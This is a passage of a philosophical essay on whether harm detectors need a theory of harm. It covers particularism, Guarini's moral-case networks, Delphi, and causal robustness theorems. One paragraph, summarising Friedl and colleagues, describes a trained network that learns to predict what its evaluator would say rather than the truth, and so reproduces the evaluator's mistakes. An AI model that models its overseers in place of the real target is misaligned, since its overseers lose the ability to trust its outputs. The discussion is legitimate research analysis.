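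Jay Garfield objected that a pattern has to be short and clear enough for a human to learn. If the pattern behind "game" were short and clear, somebody would probably have written it down by now, and nobody has. The Canberrans can answer that people follow patterns they cannot state. Speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could give the rule. Tsu replies that the Canberrans still have to explain how anyone learns a pattern so complex. This is a fair demand, but a missing explanation doesn't show that there is no pattern. The demand is also less pressing for a network, which can store far more detail than a person can survey.

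Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, took up the question in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). Critics had argued that people learn moral concepts from instances, and that the instances must therefore be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy called this inference unsound, citing the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people learn most concepts by picking up features of typical examples, which other examples may lack. In Rosch's experiments, people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. Tsu argues that the Canberrans cannot easily explain this difference, because they attribute both judgements to a feature that robins and penguins share.

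The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may well recognize 7 as odd faster than 1,643 even though all odd numbers share an exact property. The Canberrans could also accept the theory without giving up their own view. If people call something a bird when it is similar enough to a typical bird, then everything they call a bird shares that degree of similarity. Whether this is a real pattern depends on what "similar" means.

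John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests another possibility, that knowing a concept consists in knowing certain defaults and when to give them up. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that the Canberrans' view cannot accommodate defaults, because a feature with exceptions is not common to all the cases.

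But somebody who handles the exceptions reliably must be able to tell when they arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on generalism summarizes an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that moral skill is possible only if morality itself follows a pattern. On their view, there must be finitely many features that can serve as reasons, and finitely many conditions that determine, in regular ways, when they do. Critics reply that real people may not be that skilled. They may judge well over a wide range of cases and still fail in utterly novel ones. If so, their success does not show that a pattern covers every case.

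Dancy's own picture of moral knowledge requires even less regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which defends this picture, compares knowing what cruelty can contribute to a situation with knowing the word "and". English speakers understand "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without reducing either use to a central one. A person with experience of cruelty likewise knows a range of differences it can make, and can use past cases to see what to look for in a new one, though they don't determine the answer. A Canberran would ask how such knowledge extends to new cases if the range has no pattern. Dancy suggested that neural networks might help to answer this. Guarini (2010) questions that suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, using networks that classify moral cases (described in "Networks trained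 on moral verdicts alone").

McDowell offers the most radical alternative. He thought that what unites a moral category may be what its users share, including interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous or what resembles what. Wittgenstein called this a form of life. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, while an observer from elsewhere may notice everything that several such dances have in common and still have no idea why anyone would call them pious.

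The Canberrans can agree that a foreigner would have to live among the locals to learn the word. A pattern could exist even if people can come to see it only in this way. McDowell said only that the acts themselves need not share a pattern. His proposal undermines the claim that learning requires a pattern, but it does not show that any moral category lacks one.

If McDowell is right, labels for piety carry information about a community's outlook as well as about dances. "What the labels measure" examines how far annotators share such an outlook. A detector that starts from a language model has some access to it, because the model has processed a great deal of text by people who use words like "cruel" and "pious". The detector can use their habits of speech as evidence about new cases even if it shares none of their concerns.

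### Jade and the measure of similarity

The Canberrans also have an argument that does not depend on learning. Words apply to things because of how those things are, so people who treat similar cases differently have to explain why. Defenders of abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who reject contraception as unnatural have to explain why they accept spectacles. If the acts we call right shared no other pattern, the Canberrans think it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently to them and to nothing else.

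Tsu replies with the example of jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry and can look quite different, but people apply it consistently to both and to nothing else. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu dismisses this shared property as trivial. Acts of stealing and killing likewise share the property of being one or the other, and that is not a moral principle.

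A description can be good enough for a detector and still leave out the reason for the category. A laboratory could use the two-item list "jadeite or nephrite" to sort every new stone correctly as jade or not jade. But the list poorly explains why people group the two minerals together, which may have more to do with history than with chemistry.

Tsu's other objection is harder to answer. Jadeite and nephrite are similar by some measures and dissimilar by others, so the demand to treat similar things alike means nothing until somebody chooses a measure. Philosophers usually illustrate this with "grue", a made-up word for things that look green if examined up to today and blue if examined later. Every green emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. A learner cannot work out from the examples alone which word they illustrate, so something in the learner has to favour one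 way of extending them to new cases.

For a neural network, that preference comes from its architecture, its earlier training and the way it learns from the labels, which together determine which texts it treats as alike. The discussion of the lookup table in the first section left open whether a measure of similarity must encode a theory of harm, and the jade example partly answers that question. The measure has to group the cases as the labels do, but it can use features unrelated to why people group them that way.

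Non-moral categories raise the same problems. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, observe that grouping tin openers together makes no sense from the perspective of physics, which has no notion of purpose. Väyrynen argues that if moral terms are shapeless, many other terms are shapeless in the same way, perhaps including "pain" and "belief". Image classifiers can still learn to recognise tin openers in photographs because tin openers tend to look alike, even though their looks are not what makes them tin openers. So even if a category has no shape at one level of description, a learner may find features at that level that pick out most of its ordinary members.

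### The pattern in a classifier's verdicts

The Canberrans had to infer that human learners follow a pattern, but a trained classifier doesn't require that inference. Once its threshold is fixed, a finite list of numbers and the instructions for combining them determine its verdict on every text it can take in. The texts it flags therefore have a pattern of some kind. Anyone with the numbers and instructions can state that pattern without moral terms, since even a clerk who had no idea what an injury was could do the arithmetic.

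Knowing that a classifier follows a pattern tells us very little about whether the pattern matches harm, because a lookup table or a network with random weights follows one too. Nearly all the injurious snippets in Redwood's test set fit the final classifier's pattern, but so did a much larger number of harmless ones.

Correct verdicts on new cases are better evidence of a match, but only for cases like those in the test. Suppose that in a set of jokes, every demeaning one mocks one of five ethnic groups and no harmless one does. A detector that flags mockery of any of these five groups will get every joke right, including new jokes from the same source. It has learned a common feature with "or" in it, as the Canberrans describe. But it will let through a joke that mocks a sixth group, even though the annotators would call that joke demeaning. The argument from learning shows that the detector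 found some pattern in the cases it was trained on, but that pattern doesn't match the annotators' judgments.

If a detector agreed with competent judges on every possible case, that would be strong evidence against shapelessness. No network could store a separate verdict for every possible text, so a nonmoral description vastly shorter than the full list of verdicts would have to fit the category. But no test could come close to showing that a detector agrees with the judges on every case. A detector's mistakes do not establish shapelessness, because the network may have been too small or trained on too few examples.

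Even a description that matched perfectly might not count as a theory. If moral facts supervene on other facts, one could in principle list every complete nonmoral situation with its correct verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on generalism, both sides of the debate over particularism generally agree that such a list would not be a moral principle. It would be enormously long, include irrelevant details, and not explain why any act was wrong. Guarini's paper relies on a similar idea, a "surveyable standard", which has limited length and complexity.

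A network's numbers are far more compact than that list, but they have some of the same faults. They determine verdicts on new cases, which is half of what a theory of harm has to do. The other half is to explain what makes the cases harmful, and the numbers do not separate the features that matter from those that merely accompany them. An engineer can calculate the verdict on any one text from the numbers but, unlike the makers of a smoke alarm, cannot tell from them alone what kind of text the detector will get wrong. A much shorter description of the same verdicts, in terms of victims and wounds for instance, would be a better candidate for a theory, but the argument from learning does not guarantee that one exists.

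## Networks trained on moral verdicts alone

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested the idea by training a network on moral verdicts and then examining its internal activity. *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) explains that the aim was to understand human ethical reasoning, not to build ethics into machines. But the network takes a description of an action and returns a verdict, much as a harm detector does, and it is small enough to study closely.

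### Jack, Jill and eighteen phrases

The Moral Case Classifier has 57 units: 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the description draws on six motives and eight consequences, such as self-defence, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people. Each name, action, motive and consequence has its own pattern of eight input numbers, which makes eighteen patterns in total.

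The network receives a case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it first receives the pattern for "Jill", which sets the values of the hidden units. The network then copies those values to the context units, which feed them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase, "kills". The context units therefore act as a working memory, and by the last phrase the hidden units reflect the whole case. The correct output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. The training data contained no moral rules and no reasons for any verdict.

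Guarini trained networks in two ways. In straight training, the target output stays at zero until the case is complete. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case while it is coming in. With "Jill kills Jack in self-defence, and many innocents suffer", for example, it might have to give one verdict after "self-defence" and another at the end. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that could not learn from whole cases.

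A likely reason is that straight training gives no useful feedback on the early phrases, so the network has to carry them forward without knowing which ones matter. Subcases also provide more information, because the verdicts before and after a phrase is added come close to showing which way that phrase shifts the verdict, even though nobody has stated a rule.

### What the hidden units showed

After the network reads a case, its hidden units hold 24 numbers, which place the case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini analysed these points with principal component analysis, which redraws the axes so that the points vary most along the first, next most along the second, and so on. Along the first axis, the permissible cases lay on one side and the impermissible ones on the other.

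This separation is unsurprising, because the output unit calculates its verdict from the same 24 numbers, so training has to separate permissible cases from impermissible ones. The arrangement within each group is more informative. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents each moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. On the fifth axis, permissible cases scored high if somebody gained freedom from a burden or if many innocent lives were saved, and higher still if both happened. The training included no information about which cases were alike, so these similarities were a by-product of learning the verdicts.

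The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compared pregnancy from rape to waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant from rape may have an abortion. Some critics reply that disconnecting yourself only allows someone to die, whereas abortion kills.

In line with these critics, Guarini labeled allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible and killing for the same reason as impermissible. After training on four examples of each kind, the network gave the matching verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind. Yet when Guarini measured distances between the hidden-unit patterns, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. The hidden-unit patterns thus preserved the resemblance that Thomson's argument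 relied on, even though the network's verdicts contradicted hers.

This result depends on what "closer" means. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. Suppose the permissible cases are centred on 0 with a typical spread of 3, and the impermissible ones on 10 with a spread of 1. A case at 7 is 3 units from the impermissible centre and 7 from the permissible one. But it is 3 spreads from the impermissible centre and only about 2.3 from the permissible one, so by this measure it is closer to the permissible group. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different answer.

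### Rules that settle a case and rules that only count

Guarini distinguishes two kinds of moral standard to describe what the network had learned. A total standard settles the verdict. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did wrong, whatever else we find out. A contributory standard determines only whether a feature counts for or against an act. If "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but self-defence may outweigh it.

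A strong contributory standard also fixes how much the feature counts. Guarini uses a weaker standard, which fixes the direction but lets the amount vary. Planning may make a killing worse if the killer is a bank robber, and less bad if an army is planning how to fight a defensive war within the law. Some conditions may also switch a feature off altogether, as when a promise no longer binds someone who cannot keep it. Guarini thinks a contributory standard can still hold when many conditions change a feature's weight, but that the list of conditions that switch the feature on or off has to be short enough for a person to use in reasoning.

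Guarini argues that weak contributory standards describe the network well. When tested on "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, the network output "impermissible", although it had never been trained directly on such a case. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless pattern but kept freedom from a burden, the network output "permissible". This suggests that killing counts toward "impermissible" and freedom from a burden toward "permissible", and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present.

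A holist could reply that killing to escape a burden counts as an indivisible whole, however its parts count in other cases. The verdicts alone cannot rule this out, so Guarini examines the hidden units. If the combination were indivisible, it would be hard to explain why adding freedom from a burden moves a case towards the permissible end, or why the result lies closer to the permissible cases than killing for money does. Guarini also argues that a learner with no general tendencies would be no better than a lookup table.

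### Whose standards are they?

Someone could object that these standards exist only in Guarini's description of the network. But the description fits the reported verdicts. If killing counts as −2, freedom from a burden as +1 and allowing to die as 0, the sum gives the right verdict in every case just described. The description also explains the network's response to a pattern that was not in its training data, which a summary of the training labels could not do.

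But a weak contributory standard is easy to satisfy because it rules out only a change in the direction of a factor's effect and permits almost any change in its weight. It therefore permits Guarini's explanation of the clash between the verdict and the hidden units, which supposes that freedom outweighs killing at the hidden layer and killing outweighs freedom at the output. A harder test would be to look for a context in which replacing "allows to die" with "kills" makes the output more permissible. With only eighteen phrases, somebody could check nearly every combination. Guarini describes tests in a few contexts and calls the analysis preliminary.

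Even if no reversal turned up, much of the credit would belong to the person who prepared the data. That person had already divided each case into morally relevant features, so the network never had to detect that a story involved a killing or a burden. Guarini illustrates this limit with two cases, one in which a person rapes another and one in which a person enslaves another. Both violate somebody's autonomy, but a network like this one could not connect them unless the descriptions included this fact.

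The network did supply a way to extend the labels from 59 cases to others. Guarini says the network's standards are implicit in the connection weights and would become explicit only if another system extracted and represented them, which it might do incorrectly. The standards might also be too long for anyone to read. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* points out that computers can use rules that people cannot consciously follow. Debian 4.0, an operating system, had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about a thousand volumes. A much larger network that followed a standard of that length would have a general rule that no auditor could read in full.

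### Correcting a verdict

In earlier work on these networks, Guarini asked what happens when a verdict needs revising. One method uses contrast cases, which are nearly alike but receive different verdicts, such as killing someone and allowing someone to die to escape the same burden. Someone who doubts the verdicts can ask whether the one difference between the cases is important enough to justify them. Guarini concluded that a network classifier could not fully account for moral reasoning, because identifying the difference that matters seems to require principles. A designer who builds a system that cannot revise the verdicts it was first trained on is assuming that those verdicts were all correct.

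As with jade, something has to determine which similarities and differences count. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini is inclined to accept that this requires general constraints on relevance, but doubts that these constraints have to be total standards.

Verdicts can also leave out comparisons needed for revision. Suppose a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people behind him will die unless he moves. They might kill him, wound him gravely or ask him to make an effort. Even if all three acts are permissible, someone who wants to defend the killing would do better to compare it with the wounding than with the request. According to Guarini, this is because killing and wounding count against an act even when saving lives outweighs them. Labels that mark all three acts as permissible would not record what the killing and the wounding have in common.

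Even so, the network itself may not need to contain principles before someone can correct it. An engineer persuaded by Thomson could relabel the four training cases of killing to escape a burden and retrain the network. But its verdicts on other killings might change too, and the engineer would need a standard for judging which changes were improvements. As with the smoke alarm, the people who maintain the device could be the ones who hold the theory. Retraining is also slower than the way people revise their judgments. Guarini notes that someone who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see rape and slavery as alike, whereas the network might have to go through its whole training set again with new descriptions of the cases.

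### Delphi

Delphi applied the same approach to ordinary English. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gave a later account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

 

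Delphi takes a situation or a question and returns a class (good, bad or discretionary) with a short comment. Its answers change with context: it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, the best of the general language models that Jiang and colleagues tested without worked examples, matched them 79.5% of the time. The comparison favours Delphi, because it was trained on judgements from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples.

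Training on situations with added context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave better results than training only on simple ones, such as "speaking", even with a seventh as much data (89.7% against 87.1%). As Guarini found with subcases, the learner did better when its examples showed how further details affect a verdict.

Delphi's moral training also helped it detect hate speech. After further training on 100 examples from one hate speech collection, Delphi outperformed similar models that lacked the moral training. It did so on both that collection and a different one, so the benefit held under at least one modest distribution shift.

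Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may come from confusing how the world is with how it ought to be. Delphi also got some queries from the public wrong, including "mass genocide for greater good", and it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

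### What the critics objected to

Delphi's developers presented it as a description of people's moral judgements, without endorsing those judgements as correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that it is instead an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns what people ought to do. The form of Delphi's answers supports this reply, since a person who asks "Should I yell at my co-worker?" and reads that it is rude has received advice rather than a report of what people think.

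Critics also object that Delphi averages opinions. Under the penalty used to train Redwood's classifier, for example, if 60 of 100 annotators call the same act wrong, the score with the lowest average penalty is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 then turns the majority's view into the verdict. Majority views can contradict one another even if each annotator's views are consistent. Suppose three annotators consider whether a joke mocks disabled people, whether such mockery is always wrong, and whether telling the joke was wrong. The first answers yes to all three. The second thinks the joke mocks them but that such mockery is sometimes acceptable, as it was here. The third thinks such mockery is always wrong but that this joke isn't mockery and was fine to tell. By two votes to one, the joke is mockery, such mockery is always wrong, and telling the joke was not wrong.

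A detector that reproduced all three majority verdicts would match every label but contradict itself. No annotator holds all three verdicts, so they should not be treated as a theory that the annotators share. The example does not show how often such conflicts occur in Delphi's training data, but measuring accuracy on each question separately could not reveal them.

### Adding principles to learned verdicts

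Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from verdicts is not enough. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's judgements about particular cases. Rawls later argued that ethics has to correct judgements and principles against each other. Delphi had learned from judgements without using principles to correct them, which left it open to any prejudice that its annotators shared.

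The researchers first tried to correct Delphi with more data. They took 78,131 queries from its public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three annotators check the answer to each. The retrained model, Delphi+, gave answers that conflicted with 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%. The researchers had used principles to choose the queries, but they still gave the model only labelled examples.

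The second remedy was a hybrid system that combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". For "shooting a bear to save your child", the system applies the rules and runs Delphi on the whole act, several paraphrases and the separate parts. It then marks which judgements conflict and looks for the verdict that best resolves the conflicts. A person can inspect the judgements behind the verdict and change a rule. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of morally extreme queries designed to cause errors, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

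These results modestly support using explicit principles, which helped with unusual cases and made errors easier to trace but slightly worsened performance on ordinary cases. The hybrid still needs learned models to recognise whether an act involves killing or pain, and therefore whether a written rule applies.

### Smaller changes and smaller networks

Later work has cast doubt on what high accuracy in this field means. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, one of the four collections in the Norm Bank. Their accuracy was initially 99.8%. Fitzgerald then tested them on contrast cases, made by changing the situations slightly, sometimes by only three to five words, so that the correct label reversed. Accuracy fell to as low as 51%, about what guessing would achieve if the two labels were equally common. This suggests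 that the classifiers had relied heavily on features that the changes left in place.

Delphi did better on a similar test. When its developers added context to simple situations, its judgements always shifted in the same direction as people's. But the developers wrote only 259 situations for that study, and Fitzgerald's figures are for different classifiers, so the two results do not conflict.

Researchers have also returned to networks that read prepared features. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), Goel, Das and Chopra trained a network with 104,000 adjustable numbers on the Moral Machine data, in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. The network's input was the number of each type of character in each group. It correctly predicted 77% of choices in scenarios that were not in its training data. On average, including a pregnant woman in a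 group raised the network's output in favor of saving that group by 12 percentage points, and including a criminal lowered it by 10.

A feature that counts in favour on average could still count against in some contexts, so an average like this does not establish a contributory standard. Goel and colleagues also gave each type of character a fixed weight and added up the weights on each side, which amounts to a set of strong contributory standards. The sums agreed with the network's choice in 92.1% of test scenarios, compared with 77.7% for always guessing the more common choice. This short rule therefore accounts for most of the network's behaviour.

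The network's preference could depend on which group came first, which no sensible rule would allow. Goel and colleagues had to average its answers over both orders to remove the effect. Guarini's networks raised a similar problem. In *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, Guarini and Benko (2016) compared a network whose verdicts could depend on the order of information with one whose verdicts could not. The order-sensitive network learned better and coped better with noise. Sensitivity to order may therefore come with useful abilities, but a list of moral reasons cannot fully describe a detector that has it.

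Goel and colleagues then looked for the weighted sum inside their network. The activity of 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of it predicted with about 95% accuracy which side the sum favoured. Yet disabling those neurons only lowered the agreement between the network's choices and the sums from 92.1% to 90.8%. The rule was easy to read from these neurons, but the choices barely depended on them. "Finding out what a detector represents" discusses this discrepancy.

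## When coping with change requires a causal model

A detector can fail even when no single post looks unusual, because the posts as a group have changed. Suppose a detector flags every post that contains a certain slur and no others. Its training data has 100 harmful posts and 900 harmless ones. The slur appears in 90 of the harmful posts and 18 of the harmless ones, so the detector classifies 90 + 882 = 972 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 97.2%.

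A year later, 100 posts in every 1,000 are still harmful. But abusive users have learned to avoid the slur, and members of the group it insults have started using it among themselves. It now appears in 30 of the harmful posts and 180 of the harmless ones. The same detector gets 30 + 720 = 750 posts right, so its accuracy is 75%, below the 90% it would get by flagging nothing.

The slur was a proxy cue that worked well in training, when 83% of the posts containing it were harmful (90 of 108). A year later, only 14% are (30 of 210). Fresh labels would reveal the problem but would not fix a detector that uses only the slur. Among the later posts without it, 9% are harmful (70 of 790). Because both rates are below half, the most accurate rule based on the slur alone is to flag nothing. To do better, the detector has to use other features of the posts.

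Several researchers have tried to prove that any system that copes with enough changes like this one must contain a model of what causes them. If that were true of harm detectors, it would support the claim that a detector needs a theory of harm to stay accurate when the cases change.

### Equal in training, different afterwards

Suppose a second detector identifies attacks on a person or group, however they are worded, and also classifies 97.2% of the training posts correctly. Testing both detectors on more posts from the same source would not show which is better. A year later, the second detector may still be 97.2% accurate because people still attack each other, while the slur detector's accuracy has fallen to 75%.

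This problem is usually called underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree about other cases. In the example, only 28 of the 1,000 training posts distinguish the slur from harm (10 harmful posts without the slur and 18 harmless posts with it). A network that has learned to detect the slur can therefore gain at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy by learning anything more. As with "green" and "grue", something other than the examples has to determine which rule the network learns.

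One of the competing rules may be a model of the person who wrote the labels. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. A network trained on these labels could learn to predict whether code is correct, or what the engineer would say about it. If every training label is right, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

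Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. They call a system robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions under every shift, as measured by its training score. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a learner can predict, every robustly capable system will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes, because those verdicts earn the best score. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce one that imitates the evaluator and will therefore make mistakes wherever the evaluator would.

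The second result shows only that this can happen, and doesn't estimate how often. Real training methods may well favour some rules over others, but the labels don't guarantee that they favour the right one. The first result matters more for harm detectors, because annotators make predictable mistakes. If they regularly miss veiled insults, the detector that best matches their labels will miss them too, and it might model the annotators much better than it models insults.

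### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The title suggests a quick argument about harm detectors. A detector that keeps its error rate low while the posts change looks like a good regulator, so it must be a model of whatever produces harmful posts.

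Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's action and *Z* the outcome. They count a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, *H(Z)*. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem, the simplest regulators that minimise *H(Z)* choose their action by a fixed rule, *R = h(S)*.

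Wentworth (2021) explains the reasoning in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose that in the same weather a thermostat sometimes picks a setting that leaves the room at 20 degrees and sometimes one that leaves it at 21. The temperature would be more predictable if the thermostat always picked the setting that produces whichever of these temperatures is more common overall. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. It might still choose at random between two settings that lead to the same temperature, but this adds complexity for no benefit, so the simplest regulators don't do it.

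Here, "model" means only that the action depends on the state in a fixed way. Wentworth notes that a regulator that just copied the state would qualify, however complex the system. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also qualify, if that happened to minimise the entropy. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Low entropy is an odd standard of success, since it requires only that the outcome be predictable, and the temperature of a room that is always at 45 degrees meets that standard.

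The "every" in the title is also too strong. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. In its replacement theorem, an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as signals come in. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator, so even a smoke alarm could be interpreted this way.

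Wentworth instead adds conditions that would force a regulator to keep a real model. The regulator receives some information, has to store a summary of it, and only later learns which of many different problems it has to solve. If the regulator has reason to store as little as possible and the problems are varied enough, the best summary is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. An ordinary harm detector does not meet these conditions, because it receives the whole text at once and always answers the same question about it.

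### A causal version

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more substantial theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They start with a causal model of a task in which a system observes some of the variables, makes a decision, and receives a score, *U*. For a detector, the decision is a verdict, and the score might be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A shift is a change to the variables in the model. Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change one variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value. They also allow mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. The change in the slur's use could be a mixture that leaves about 11% of posts alone, inserts the slur into 20% and removes it from the other 69%, whatever the posts are about. This assumes that inserting or removing the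 slur makes no difference to whether a post is harmful.

Let σ stand for a shift and π_σ for the decision rule that the system uses under that shift. The system's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible one:

δ = E[U | best rule under σ] − E[U | π_σ]

If the regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, then the rules π_σ together determine the true causal model, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. This model covers every variable that influences the score, even those the system never observes. If the regret is above zero but never more than δ, the rules determine an approximate model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

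|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v, where P is the true probability. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero, and it grows linearly with δ as long as δ is small compared with the best possible score. The approximate model may leave out weak causal links.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks that meet two conditions. The decision must not influence the variables that determine its score, and no single decision rule can be best under every distribution of the variables. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when one variable affects how much another varies but the score depends only on the other's average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decision rule for each shift.

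They illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To judge these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

### Which way the causes run

In their classification example, a network predicts a label from some features. The network may have enough data to learn exactly how often each combination of features and label occurs, but these frequencies do not in general determine whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

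The slur example shows why the direction of causation matters. The slur itself may make posts harmful, or writers may first decide to abuse someone and then often use the slur. Both accounts can fit the 1,000 training posts exactly. Suppose the platform becomes friendlier and the slur becomes rarer. If the slur makes posts harmful, then 83% of the posts that contain it will still be harmful, and the detector should keep flagging posts with the slur.

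But suppose abusive intentions lead people to use the slur, and only 100 posts in every 10,000 are now abusive. At the old rates, the slur appears in 90 of those posts and in 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 31% of the posts that contain it are harmful (90 of 288), so it is more accurate to let them through. If a system knows only what has changed and gives the right verdict in both situations, it must have information about the direction of causation that the training data did not provide. Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled examples from the new setting can sometimes supply this information.

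### Recovering the model from decisions

The proof relies on finding the point at which a system changes its decision. Suppose an investigator can describe any shift to a detector and see what the detector decides. In one imagined world, somebody has inserted the slur into every post. If the slur makes posts harmful at the rate in the training data, then five-sixths of these posts are harmful and the best decision is to flag them all. In another, every post contains the slur but somebody has made them all harmless, so the best decision is to flag none.

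The investigator then mixes posts from the two worlds, taking a share *q* from the world where somebody inserted the slur. Harmful posts make up 5*q*/6 of the mixture, so the best verdict changes at *q* = 60%, when half the posts are harmful. An investigator who sees the detector switch at 60% can divide 0.5 by 0.6 to recover the figure of five-sixths, without needing the detector to output a probability.

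If abusive intentions lead to the slur instead, inserting it into every post leaves 10% of posts harmful, as before. The detector should flag nothing in either world, so the investigator must mix in a world where all posts are harmful. The verdict then switches when 56% of the mix comes from the world where somebody inserted the slur. The detector's behaviour therefore shows which causal account it fits.

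A nearly optimal detector leads to a nearly correct estimate. If the detector's accuracy can fall up to two percentage points short of the best possible, it might switch when the harmful share is anywhere from 49% to 51%. The investigator's estimate of the true rate, 83.3%, would then fall between 81.7% and 85.0%. Doubling the shortfall would roughly double the error, which is the linear growth in the theorem.

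The full proof repeats this step for one variable after another, working back from those that directly affect the score. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each. They could recover the causal models from the decisions, though the errors were larger when the regret was higher.

### From the theorem to a harm detector

Richens and Everitt conclude that any sufficiently robust system must have learned a causal model, whatever its architecture or training. It would take much more argument to get from this conclusion to the claim that a harm detector needs a theory of harm.

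The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. It also counts hiding some of the system's inputs as a shift. A detector that works on three platforms and keeps working through two years of changing slang has handled only a tiny fraction of these shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less of it.

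The theorem also concerns a family of decision rules, one for each shift, and the system is told which shift has happened. In the blending example, every post contained the slur and the right verdict depended only on *q*. An ordinary detector applies one rule to the text and does not receive *q*, so it gives the same text the same verdict on a gaming site and in a support group. Richens and Everitt reply that telling a system about a shift only makes its job easier, so their theorem also applies to systems that cope without being told. This is right, but a detector with one fixed rule is not such a system. The theorem assumes that the best rule varies with the shift, so a fixed rule must do badly under some shifts.

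A detector with a memory might do better. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over many steps without being told which environment they are in. It proves that if two environments require incompatible actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that situation. Similarly, if a phrase is abuse on one forum and affectionate teasing on another, a detector that reads each post in isolation has to be wrong on one of them. A detector that also reads the surrounding conversation could work out which forum it is on.

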